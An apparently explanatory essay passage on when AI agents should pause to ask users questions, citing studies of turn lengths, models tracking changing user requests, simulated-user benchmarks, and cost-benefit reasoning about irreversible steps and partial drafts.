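A low rate of questions isn't necessarily a fault. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and Baumann and colleagues found about 20. When a mistake wastes less than a minute of the agent's work, a one-minute question takes more time than it could save. By finishing the turn, the agent is in effect checking back with a draft, which the user can correct. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes in Anthropic's data or 55 minutes in the public logs. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how agents behave on a six-hour job,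 where questions matter much more.

Baumann and colleagues also classified users by how they behaved during a session. The most common type kept a stable goal and corrected the details. Users who redirected the goal partway through accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8% of the others. These figures may undercount unformed goals, because someone who settles on a tone after seeing a page would probably be classified as correcting a detail.

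### Keeping up with a goal that changes

A check helps only if the agent acts on what it learns. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested whether models keep up when a request changes during a conversation. They took problems with known answers and worked backwards. By the final message, the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for, and a language model invents what she wanted earlier. Three kinds of change connect the two:

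- **Reveal:** she adds a detail, such as being vegan, after asking for a restaurant.
- **Revision:** she replaces a detail, such as New York with Brooklyn.
- **Switch:** she moves to a related task, such as booking a table after finding the restaurant.

Each conversation in the main experiment included two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven messages. The original problem's checker then scored the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers first when the model received the whole problem at once, then when the request changed.

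| | Grade-school mathematics | Database queries | Web research | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The drop in mathematics is striking because the problems are so easy for these models. The software results are less certain because there were only 50 tasks, and GPT 5.5 went from solving 43 to solving 40.

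GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on the software tasks when the request changed, but they didn't necessarily misunderstand every request. After each message, an agent could make up to 100 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit, mostly by searching the code. Fewer than 4% of calls executed anything. The researchers had doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which reached it more readily, so DeepSeek's unchanged 76% isn't comparable with the zeros.

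The drop in scores came from changes to the request rather than the length of the conversation. GPT 5.1 scored 87% in mathematics after three changes, 87.5% when three messages that only repeated earlier ones were added, and 82% when three further changes were added instead. Switches lowered scores the most. On database queries with two switches, restating the user's full current request at every message raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, not far below the 80% it scored when given the whole problem at once. An agent could keep such a summary itself, though the one in the experiment came from the script and was always correct.

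The script also limits what we can learn from the experiment about unformed goals. The researchers fixed the final request before the conversation began, and the user changes her mind on schedule, whatever the agent shows her. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can track a changing goal, but not whether it can help someone form one. The owner would need an agent that can do both, because a draft might persuade her to drop the grandmother story, and the agent would then have to stop writing for the old plan.

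Other tests use more responsive users. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user inspects the agent's work, reveals requirements gradually and asks for revisions. This setup roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilds tasks from real coding sessions and finds that more capable agents need less correction. But the simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* still works towards a goal set in advance, and *SWE-Together* works best when the user's goals are clearly defined.

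### Irreversible steps, partial drafts and interruptions

So far L has meant hours of work that the agent could redo. Suppose the agent is about to announce the new website to the café's whole mailing list, and the owner would find a wrong announcement as bad as losing 40 hours of work. If there is a 5% chance that something is wrong, a question that would reveal it 90% of the time is worth about 1.6 hours after subtracting the time it takes. With six hours of repeatable work at stake, the same question would be worth six minutes.

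An agent that always stopped before irreversible steps might not have to stop often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That would be about four in a run of 500 actions. The agent can also make a step less final, for example by sending the announcement to ten regulars first.

For reversible work, a partial draft may be enough. In the invented example, the 30-minute draft was worth 1.2 hours when the goal was unformed. A ten-minute sketch would do better if it had at least a 57% chance of revealing the problem. To settle the tone, the agent could describe three dishes in each of two tones and leave the photographs and booking form for later. The owner couldn't tell from three dishes whether she would tire of chatty descriptions over a whole menu, so she should see more than the sketch before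 the site goes live.

Repeated checks quickly become less useful. If the first draft has a 70% chance of catching a mistake and the agent corrects whatever it catches, the chance that the agent is still on the wrong track falls from 40% to 12%. A second draft equally likely to catch a mistake would save an average of 0.12 × 0.7 × 6 hours, almost exactly the half-hour it takes. It would probably save less, because a similar draft tends to miss the same mistakes.

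The rule also counts an hour of the agent's time the same as an hour of the owner's. If she values the agent's time at a tenth of her own, six lost hours count as only 36 minutes of hers, and a ten-minute question about a formed goal is worth three minutes instead of two hours. She may reasonably prefer to let the agent finish before looking at the result. This doesn't apply to the mailing list, where the loss would be hers.

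Approving every action would take far more of her time, nearly three hours for 500 approvals at 20 seconds each. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Experienced Claude Code users let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

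An agent can also ask a question and keep working. It could send the owner the two sketches at the start and build the booking form while it waits, since the form doesn't depend on the tone. She could reply after the lunch rush, and neither would lose much time. If she hasn't replied when the form is finished, the agent has to decide whether to wait or guess. A guess is easier to justify if she can still change the text later.
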